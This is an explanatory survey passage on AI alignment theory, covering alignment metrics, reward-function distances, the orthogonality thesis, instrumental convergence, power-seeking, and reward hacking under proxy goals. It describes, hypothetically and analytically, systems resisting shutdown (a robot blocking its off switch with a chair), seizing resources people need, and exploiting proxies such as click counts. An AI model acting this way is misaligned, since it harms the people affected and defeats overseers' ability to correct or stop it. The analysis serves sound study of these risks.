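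In their main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beachfront road. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. If one passenger wants only to see the sea, the alignment between that passenger and their car is about 0.05 over the four combinations of routes.

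A car's individual capability measures where its payoff falls between the worst (0) and the best (1) it could get, given what the other car does. If the other car is on the motorway, this car gets 3 by joining it and 2 by taking the beachfront. A car that takes the beachfront by mistake has a capability of 0, even though its passenger gets the view. Similarly, the cheese-hating mouse that clears the family's floor by always taking the worst step has an alignment and a capability of 0.

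Sourbut and colleagues count every outcome the players could bring about, including those they would never choose. They reason that the outcome reached depends on the players' abilities, which shouldn't change how far their preferences agree. This reasoning still allows leaving out outcomes that are impossible in a particular kitchen, since the players couldn't reach them however able they were.

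Perfect alignment between each machine and its owner doesn't guarantee a good result. If two owners face a prisoner's dilemma, two capable and perfectly aligned machines will both defect, and the owners will get 1 each instead of 3. Sourbut and colleagues therefore also measure how similar the machines' goals are and how well the machines cooperate. Machines that cooperate perfectly can still favour one owner too much if the strengths of their preferences are out of proportion to their owners'.

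To test these ideas, they generated 25 random games at each setting, with about ten outcomes per game. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The owners' average payoff rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability in these small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from a limited sample of outcomes and payoffs, because estimating capability requires knowing what else the machines could have achieved.

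### Distances between reward functions

Comparing systems that act over many steps is harder, because very different rewards can express the same goal. In the three-square corridor, the mouse got 1 for each move that ended at the cheese. Adding a potential of 10 to the middle square changed nearly every reward but not the best policy. Across all nine pairs of starting and finishing squares, weighted equally, the correlation between the original and altered rewards is −0.27, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the two goals were somewhat opposed.

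*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a distance called EPIC, which first converts each reward function R to a standard form.

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here the system takes action a in state s and reaches s′, γ is the discount, and E averages over states S and S′ and actions A chosen at random. Any potential cancels out. In the corridor, both reward functions become 2/3 for a move that ends at the cheese and −1/3 for any other move. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it to a distance.

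EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for orthogonal ones and 1 for opposite ones. The two corridor rewards are equivalent, so their distance is 0. Gleave and colleagues prove that if the distance between two reward functions is small, a policy that is optimal for one can't do much worse under the other than the best policy for that other function. The guarantee extends to new environments, as long as the comparison gave enough weight to the transitions that occur there.

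Watching a system can give a misleading impression of whether its goal is aligned with a person's. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, while a system prefers A to C and C to B. The system goes to A, as the person wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the person's least favourite. If A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the person and 1, −1 and 0 for the system, and every transition has equal weight, the rewards have a correlation of 0.5 and an EPIC distance of 0.5. The distance stays at 0.5 when A is unreachable, because EPIC is designed to include transitions that are currently impossible but could become possible elsewhere. Over B and C alone, however, the two goals are completely opposed.

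*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances that take the environment into account. These distances don't depend on states that the system can't reach, or on how a reward is spread over the possible results of an action if the expected reward is the same. Two reward functions are then at distance 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. With A unreachable, the person and the system in the previous example would be as far apart as possible.

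A STARC distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst harm from pursuing the wrong reward. Switching to a policy that scores at least as high under one reward function can only slightly lower the score under the other if the distance is small, but some such switch lowers it a lot if the distance is large. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give the second guarantee for every environment at once. For example, if the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies do equally well and a wrong goal does no harm. Skalse and colleagues can give the guarantee because they define each distance for one particular environment.

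"STARC: A General Framework For Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compares 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. A STARC distance between two rewards correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss from optimising the wrong one, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance measure. The paper also tests a STARC distance on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. On the scale used, equivalent rewards should be 0 apart, orthogonal ones about 1.41 and opposite ones 2.

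| Reward function | Estimated distance from the true one |
|---|---|
| The true one with random potentials added | 0.90 |
| Adds a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true one | 1.71 |

The table ranks the reward functions correctly, but the one in the top row is equivalent to the true reward and should be at a distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues think that noise in their estimates made the distances too large. The estimates were accurate enough to rank these rewards, but not to show that two goals are the same.

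One can also treat reward functions as arrows and measure the angle between them, after removing any differences that no policy can affect. The angle is 0 degrees for aligned goals, 90 for orthogonal ones and 180 for opposed ones. Skalse and colleagues mention the option of setting the angle to 90 degrees when one party is indifferent. The mouse's goal would then be orthogonal to the family's when the lunch is in the cupboard. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use such angles and note that two random arrows are nearly orthogonal when there are many dimensions. With 10,000 independent random utilities for each party, the correlation would typically be within about 0.01 of zero. But people don't choose machines' goals at random, so this is weak evidence about the goals of actual machines.

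All these distances require both reward functions as inputs, so they don't help an observer who can't tell whether a mouse loves or hates cheese.

### Groups whose members disagree

A system often affects people who disagree. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures misalignment in a group of people and machines as the chance that two randomly chosen members have conflicting goals. The paper calculates this chance separately for each area of life, because two members may agree about one thing and disagree about another.

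Suppose ten people share an office, and five want it at 20 degrees while five want 23. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 disagree, so the misalignment is 25/45, or 0.56. In a very large group, an even split between two goals gives 0.5 and an even split between four gives 0.75.

Kierans and colleagues also allow for partial conflicts and for how much each party cares. In one example, a shop's recommender helps a customer reorder groceries quickly, but late at night it leads them to buy holiday decorations they later return. Misalignment among the customer, the shop and the recommender is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods. The researchers chose the levels of conflict themselves, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

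A drawback is that the score gives every member the same chance of selection, however much power they have. Suppose all ten office workers want 20 degrees but the thermostat is set to 23. Of the 55 pairs, 10 disagree, so the misalignment is 0.18. If the thermostat is instead set to 20 and one worker wants 23, 10 pairs still disagree and the score is the same, even though everybody is too hot in the first office and only one person is too cold in the second. Telling these cases apart would require calculating the thermostat's alignment with each worker separately.

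### Two thermostats and a wall-follower

Suppose a thermostat's user wants the room at 20 degrees and sets the dial to 20. If the user's utility and the thermostat's both fall by 1 for each degree away from 20, their goals are perfectly aligned. The thermostat isn't trying to do what anyone wants, so Christiano's definition either excludes it or doesn't apply. It does follow instructions, so it will overheat the room if someone turns it to 26 hoping to warm up faster.

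Now suppose a landlord locks the dial at 17 to save fuel, while the tenant still wants 20. Below 17 degrees, both the tenant and the thermostat favour a warmer room, and above 20, both favour a cooler one. Between 17 and 20, the tenant wants it warmer and the thermostat "prefers" it cooler. If every whole degree from 14 to 23 counts equally, the correlation is −0.15. The same calculation from 11 to 26 gives 0.38. The appropriate range depends on the temperatures the room could reach.

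Kosoy's formula instead measures how much the thermostat helps the tenant. If the room would fall to 10 degrees without heating and the heater could bring it to 20, keeping it at 17 scores 0.7. The tenant is much better off than with no heating, even though the thermostat works against them by preventing the last three degrees of warming. It acts for the landlord throughout, so the tenant's real disagreement is with the landlord.

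A small robot that follows walls might have the goal of staying ten centimetres from the nearest one. In an empty corridor, this goal is orthogonal to the interests of people who don't care where the robot goes. If somebody fits it with a brush because dust collects along the walls, the goal becomes aligned with their wish for a clean floor. If they put a vase in its path that it can't detect, the robot will knock the vase over by staying close to the wall, so its goal is opposed to their wish to keep the vase. If the robot has no goal, only a table of responses, Kosoy's formula can still compare what it does to the vase with what it could have done.

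## Whether a goal indifferent to people leads to conflict with them

A robot with the goal of staying ten centimetres from a wall will break a vase that stands in its path, even though the goal has nothing to do with vases. Many researchers who worry about very capable AI expect such systems to cause this sort of harm on a much larger scale, without hating anyone. They argue that intelligence wouldn't make a system care about people, and that a capable system that didn't care would compete with people for things people need.

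### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that intelligence and final (terminal) goals can vary independently. In principle, a system with any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very skilled system could use all of its skill to count the grains of sand on one island.

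The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system with a strong goal of becoming less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Whether a particular goal is orthogonal to human interests is a separate question. A mouse's goal of finding food, for example, is orthogonal to a family's interests when their lunch is locked in a cupboard. If intelligence always brought kindness, the thesis would be false, but the goal of an unintelligent mouse could still be orthogonal to the family's. The thesis also allows for a highly intelligent system that wants exactly what people want.

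The thesis also doesn't imply anything about which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim that hostile AI is possible, then reason as if they had shown it to be probable. Bostrom does think it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values, but this is a separate claim about engineering.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky supports the thesis with a story about aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to better paperclip factories. All this planning depends on factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given plan would produce. A system that had paperclips as its goal could answer the same questions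 just as well without any payment.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that such a system is possible, from a strong form, that it need not be more complicated or defective than a system with another goal. Neither form covers goals that nobody could pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. They also don't imply that every design can have every goal. For example, some designs can only pursue goals about their own sensory data.

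### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that counting sand is pointless, or that harming people is wrong, and would change its goal. Bostrom replies that a system might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever else moral understanding requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. The man's preferences may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning how to satisfy them.

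Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that replies like this weaken the case for AI risk. They reconstruct that case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in virtually every area of thought, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that exceeded people in virtually every area would also be better at thinking about which goals are worth having, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal a system already has. They argue that one of the premises is false if "intelligence" means the same thing in both.

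Müller and Cannon give the example of a program that plays chess better than any person but represents nothing beyond the board. It is no threat to anyone. To become one, it would have to represent more of the world and discover that it needs electricity, or that somebody could turn it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

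In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the system could consider this question, but would need some standard for comparing goals. Suppose a paperclip maker considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, its goal is still paperclips, so it picks the option that would lead to more of them, which is usually to carry on making paperclips. Häggström sees no aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal in this way, so he thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

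Häggström says the objection succeeds only if three further claims are true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and discovering them compels the system to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If the last is false, a system could agree that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and still kill them to win more games of go. Even if all three are true, people would be safe only if morality favoured their survival. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the system might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

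Häggström shows that a single notion of intelligence can support both premises, but he admits that his argument is slightly circular because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal. The maze-solving network that headed for cheese in some mazes and the corner in others had no single goal to use as a standard. Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is safe, because they think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

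### Whether a system would keep its goal

Yudkowsky illustrates why a system might protect its goal by imagining that somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because taking the pill would lead him to kill people, which he now thinks would be terrible. Bostrom argues that a system is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to the goal.

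However, a system may be unable to pursue its goal without losing it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back.

Other systems may change their goals because of how somebody else will respond. Bostrom suggests that a system might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. In an example from Häggström, a more powerful AI orders a paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The more powerful AI will maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker obeys, but will destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find if the paperclip maker refuses. The paperclip maker obeys because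 that leads to more paperclips.

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a more general picture, in which a system's goal moves through a space of possible goals until it settles. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could settle almost anywhere, while if some morality compelled every intelligent system, they would all settle on the same goal. There might instead be a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have less freedom than the thesis suggests, and would need to start a system close to a stable goal that people could live with.

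Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that when a system gives up a goal, it isn't failing to take a required means to any goal it has. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she paints, but she doesn't press a button that would preserve her goal. On the second day she no longer has the goal, so she stops. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and couldn't neglect it once it was gone.

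In an online discussion of the paper, one critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows that her choice will prevent one. Others thought the dispute depended on how a system evaluates the future. Suppose a machine has two days left and makes ten paperclips today. It can keep its goal or switch to another one tomorrow.

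| Plan for tomorrow | Total by today's goal | Total by the goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten more paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch goals and bake ten cakes | 10 | 20 |
| Switch goals and count 1,000 grains of sand | 10 | 1,010 |

A machine that judges today and tomorrow by today's goal will keep making paperclips, but one that judges each day by the goal it has that day has no reason to prefer paperclips to cakes, and would rate switching to an easy goal highest. Southan replied that the paper doesn't assume this second way of evaluating the future. He argued that its point is only that giving up a goal frustrates nothing, so doing so doesn't have to satisfy anything.

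The critics are right about any system that ranks plans by its present goal, which is how people usually describe a planner that maximises a fixed utility function. But Southan and colleagues are right that a system could have a goal without ranking plans that way. Southan accepted that there might be other reasons to expect AI systems to preserve their goals, such as similarities to people or to current AI. He objected to deriving goal preservation from instrumental rationality alone, which doesn't affect the argument that a system would seek resources while it still has its goal.

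### From indifference to conflict

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different goals would have similar incentives. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. The aims he lists are staying in operation, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

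The argument from indifference to conflict can be set out like this.

1. A capable system has a goal that gives no weight to what happens to people.
2. For most such goals, the system can do better if it stays in operation and has more energy, materials and computing power.
3. The system can find ways to secure these things that cost it less than they are worth to it.
4. People need some of the same energy and materials, and may try to switch the system off.
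5. Cooperating with people or leaving them alone is not a better way for the system to reach its goal.
6. The system therefore takes things that people need, or stops them from interfering.

A system with a modest goal may never stop pursuing it. Bostrom considers an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted, so it can raise its expected utility by checking again, and then by building better equipment to check with. It will do this forever if it maximises expected utility, checking doesn't reduce its utility, and no other action has higher expected utility. Subtracting a little utility for each check would give it a reason to stop.

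A system whose goal concerns only one small place might still seek resources from elsewhere, to build defences or to run computers that plan how to use the place better. Bostrom assumes here that the system has technology that makes distant resources very easy to collect. He says that without such technology, collecting them may often not be worth the effort, and that the argument is also less clear when a system faces rivals of similar power.

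An AI that is indifferent to people may still cooperate with them for a while as a means to its goal. For example, an AI that calculates digits of pi could treat people well for as long as they supply it with computers. Bostrom warns that it would stop cooperating at once if it came to expect more digits without them.

### Taking energy from somebody else's region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models part of this argument mathematically. The model's universe is made up of regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up or produce resources that it can spend in any region. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility for that region is the same whatever happens there.

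In their main example, each region is a row of bits, each set to 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions.

Suppose the agent cares about a workshop with three bits, all of them 0, and is indifferent to a kitchen where people live, which also has three bits. If it leaves the kitchen alone, the best it can do is burn one workshop bit and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns all three kitchen bits, it can turn every workshop bit into a 1 and score 3.

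Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this result. If the agent can take resources from a region without any lasting cost, and can use them to achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes something from that region. They also prove that an agent that places only a small value on the region can still do best by taking from it. If an intact kitchen is worth 1.5 to the agent, leaving it alone scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is still less than 3. The agent would have to value the kitchen at more than 2 to leave it intact.

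A goal that concerns the kitchen doesn't protect it either if the goal differs from what the people living there want. An agent that wanted 1s there would rearrange the kitchen to get them, whatever pattern those people preferred.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several objections. In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force does, whereas some critics had argued that intelligent systems would trade with people and not rob them. Having more resources in space doesn't make the Earth's worthless, so the agent will take both if each yields more than the agent uses up to get it. Other critics had argued that a powerful system would ignore the Earth because resources are so abundant in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy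 in plants and other living things.

They acknowledge that the mathematics is not difficult, and most of the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The model assumes that the agent finds the best possible strategy, which in a realistic environment would require something close to omniscience. Extra resources never hinder the agent, and because only the final state counts, taking time to collect them does not hurt its result. The agent is also separate from its universe, so the model can represent its destruction only crudely. The results show what an ideal maximiser would do if resources were easy to get and useful to it, but not when an actual system would find a way to take them.

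### Counting the options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) ask in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* what an agent would do under most reward functions. Suppose a mouse is at a fork. The left passage leads to one dead end, and the right passage leads to a chamber with three. The mouse cares only about which dead end it ends up in, and each has a different value to it. There are 24 ways to assign four values to four dead ends. In 18 of them, or three quarters, the best dead end is on the right, so an optimal mouse goes right.

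"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as roughly how well an optimal agent could do from a given position, averaged over possible reward functions. If each dead end's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the single dead end is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of three is worth 0.75. The chamber that leads to three dead ends therefore gives the mouse more power.

Their theorem covers cases where the options that follow one choice match some of the options that follow another. If one shuffles any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour the choice with more options as favour the other. A switched-off system has only one possible future, while a running system may have many, so for most reward functions an optimal policy will tend to avoid being switched off.

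The theorem applies to agents that follow an optimal policy in a fully observable environment with a finite number of states. It also gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight. Designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and a trained system may be far from optimal. An agent can also gain options without taking anything from people. For example, the mouse has more power if it goes right than if it goes left, but this doesn't leave anyone else with less.

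### Is it likely that a system would seek resources?

Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and he might fail. Similarly, if a system's only goal is to bring somebody milk as soon as possible, improving its technology first would delay the milk. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. But a downside is something that a system doesn't want, Gallow says, so they are assuming something about its desires.

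Gallow then tests the convergence thesis by choosing a system's desires at random. Each complete way the world might turn out gets a random value, independent of the others. He proves that, for any two actions or long-term plans, the system is equally likely to prefer either one. If it must choose among three actions with no outcomes in common, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best.

Even so, he finds three biases. The system is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, because one certain result can have a very high value, while the values of many possible results tend to average out. In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. It also favours choices that lead to more choices later, as in the example of the mouse at the fork. Each dead end on the right is as likely to be better than the left one as worse, but three of the mouse's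 four plans begin by going right.

Gallow doubts that these biases would lead a system to harm people. One reason is that a preference for more choices isn't the same as self-preservation. Suppose a system can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. If it has random desires and commits to a plan, it will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. Another reason is that an action can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. Gallow notes that people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

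Despite Gallow's result about pairs of plans, a system is likely to begin by acquiring resources if they make many more plans possible, even though no single plan is likely. Gallow's third bias already works this way. The proofs don't settle whether resources make more plans possible than they rule out, because that depends on the system's situation.

Another reply is that Gallow's random desires are very unlike most goals. Someone who wants paperclips values two worlds almost equally if they differ only in the order in which a machine made the paperclips, but Gallow's method would give these worlds unrelated values. Most desires chosen this way are more like the utility function tailored to a twitching robot than like a wish for paperclips. Gallow has a reason to allow such desires, since a real system might care how it spends its time as well as what it achieves. But the argument for convergence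 is stronger if a system cares about simple, lasting results and not about how it gets them. People who rely on the argument should therefore give evidence that the systems they worry about have goals like that.

Some also dispute what it means for resources to help with a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the two accounts the paper considers supports the conclusion that there is a danger.

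### Why a thermostat doesn't seek power

Thermostats and simple wall-following robots are completely indifferent to people, but they don't meet most of the other conditions for conflict.

| Condition | Thermostat | Wall-following robot | What would have to be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| More resources would help | True on a night too cold for its heater | True when its battery is low | Nothing, in these situations |
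| It has actions that could secure them | It can only open or close a switch | It can move, and can push light objects | Ways to obtain fuel or power, or to control other machines |
| It represents how they would help | It detects only the temperature | It detects only the distance to a wall | A model that includes its power supply and the people who control it |
| It chooses actions for their later effects | It responds to the present temperature | It responds to the present distance | Planning, or training that rewards the same behaviour |

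A thermostat can still use resources that people need. If somebody leaves a window open all winter, it will use up their fuel. But when the tank is empty, the thermostat keeps its switch closed and does nothing to get more fuel.

Not every robot that looks after itself does so because of instrumental convergence. Suppose an engineer programs the wall-follower to drive to its charger whenever its battery is low. This keeps the robot running, but it hasn't worked out that a charged battery would help it follow walls. It would ignore a spare battery that it passed on the way.

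A system can be very skilled at one task and still lack the conditions for conflict with people. The chess program in Müller and Cannon's example plans chess moves far better than any person, but it can't plan to secure its electricity supply because it only considers positions on a board.

A system without explicit planning could still learn to gather resources. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, and it went on collecting keys it didn't need. Training had rewarded collecting them, so the agent didn't have to work out what keys were for. But the agent would learn this habit only for resources that were useful in training, and the habit wouldn't lead it to invent a new way of getting them.

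Suppose somebody gives the wall-follower a detailed model of the flat and a program that compares plans for the coming week. The program picks the plan with the most hours spent beside a wall. The wall-follower's owner turns it off for sixteen hours a day at a switch by the door, so it runs for 56 hours a week. If it pushed a heavy chair in front of the switch, it might run for nearly 168. The program would not find this plan if it compared plans only ten seconds long, or if its model left out the switch or failed to predict that the owner would use it. If the model also predicted that the owner would move the chair, the plan would gain little.

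The exact goal matters too. If the program instead ranked plans by the share of its running time spent beside a wall, running for extra hours would not raise a plan's rank, and pushing the chair across the room would lower it by taking the program away from the wall.

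## Goals that nearly match what people want

Designers usually want something that is hard to measure, such as well-informed readers, so they give the system a measurable goal that tends to go with it. Researchers call this a proxy goal. An algorithm that ranks posts by expected clicks has one, because its owners can count clicks but can't measure how much good a post does. A system with a proxy goal can do harm even if it learns exactly the goal its designers chose, unlike the CoinRun agent, which went wrong by learning a goal its designers hadn't chosen.

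### When a measure becomes a target

People often state Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues illustrate it with exams. Students who know a subject tend to pass, so exam results are a fair measure of knowledge. But students who badly need to pass may cheat, which raises their marks without teaching them anything.

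A proxy can correlate very closely with what people want, and the option that scores highest on it can still be terrible. Suppose a site has 1,000 posts, which would draw 1 click, 2 clicks and so on up to 1,000. For the first 999, the value to the reader equals the number of clicks, but the post that would draw 1,000 clicks is a scam with a value of −1,000. The correlation between clicks and value across all the posts is still 0.98.

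Now suppose the algorithm compares k posts chosen at random and shows the one that would draw the most clicks. A larger k means stronger optimisation. The scam is among the k posts with probability k/1,000, and the algorithm shows it whenever it is there. Otherwise, the winning post is worth 1,000k/(k + 1) on average. The average value to the reader is therefore

(1 − k/1,000) × 1,000k/(k + 1) − k = k(999 − 2k)/(k + 1)

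| Posts compared (k) | Average clicks | Average value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500.5 | 498.5 |
| 10 | 910.0 | 890.0 |
| 21 | 955.5 | 913.5 |
| 100 | 991.1 | 791.1 |
| 500 | 999.0 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000.0 | −1,000.0 |

Value rises with clicks until the algorithm compares 21 posts, after which value falls. Anyone who checked the algorithm while it compared ten posts would conclude that it served readers well, and could never detect the later decline from click counts alone. Where the error falls in the range of click counts matters as much as its size. If the scam drew only 500 clicks, stronger optimisation would make readers less likely to see it.

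### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail in ordinary cases, because it omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with a world that has L attributes. People's utility rises with each attribute, but the attributes share limited resources, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls. The designers can tell a robot about only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, so the robot keeps raising a proxy utility that depends on those J alone.

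In their example, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy is A + B. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

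| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers true utility by 1.86.

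Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy. The overall result can still be an improvement. If a site started with 3 of everything, the total would rise from 12 to 14.14.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility below any level one cares to name.

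1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of possible states with at least a given utility is always compact (closed and bounded).
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources the increase uses. The condition holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, every increase uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero.

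For example, suppose x + y can't exceed 0 and people's utility is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y). At x = y = 0, utility is 0. If the robot's goal is to raise x, it has to lower y by the same amount, so utility falls to −1.1 at x = 1, −18 at x = 3 and about −22,000 at x = 10. This happens because each increase in x benefits people less than the one before, while each cut in y hurts them more. A better optimiser would have the same problem, because the theorem holds for any method of maximising the proxy.

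### Keeping the proxy up to date

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up prevent the loss. One is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the recommender would be stuck at 16, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources. It is also hard to make a robot avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

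People can also revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, revision guarantees nothing, because the safest choice would be to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the proxy. If people always choose the J most sensitive attributes for the proxy, and the robot doesn't move too far between revisions, true utility keeps rising until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

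In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to choose A + B. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop.

Combining the two remedies gives a stronger guarantee. If each new proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best state for people. All of this requires that the robot let people change its goal, and that people know how much they currently care about each attribute, including those that were too hard to measure.

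### When one goal can safely replace another

It would be useful to have a proxy that is safe however hard a system optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible. They call a pair of reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

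J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If one function is the proxy and the other is the true reward, some change of policy would then raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is the set of rooms it cleans.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
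|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic over the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen |

The proxy in the top row ignores the kitchen but is still safe, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room that the proxy counts. However, if the robot can act at random, the proxy and the true reward become a hackable pair. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and nothing else scores 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.4 scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward.

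Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a system can follow any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is indifferent between all policies. The same is true if the system is limited to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies with almost no randomness. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't indifferent between all of them.

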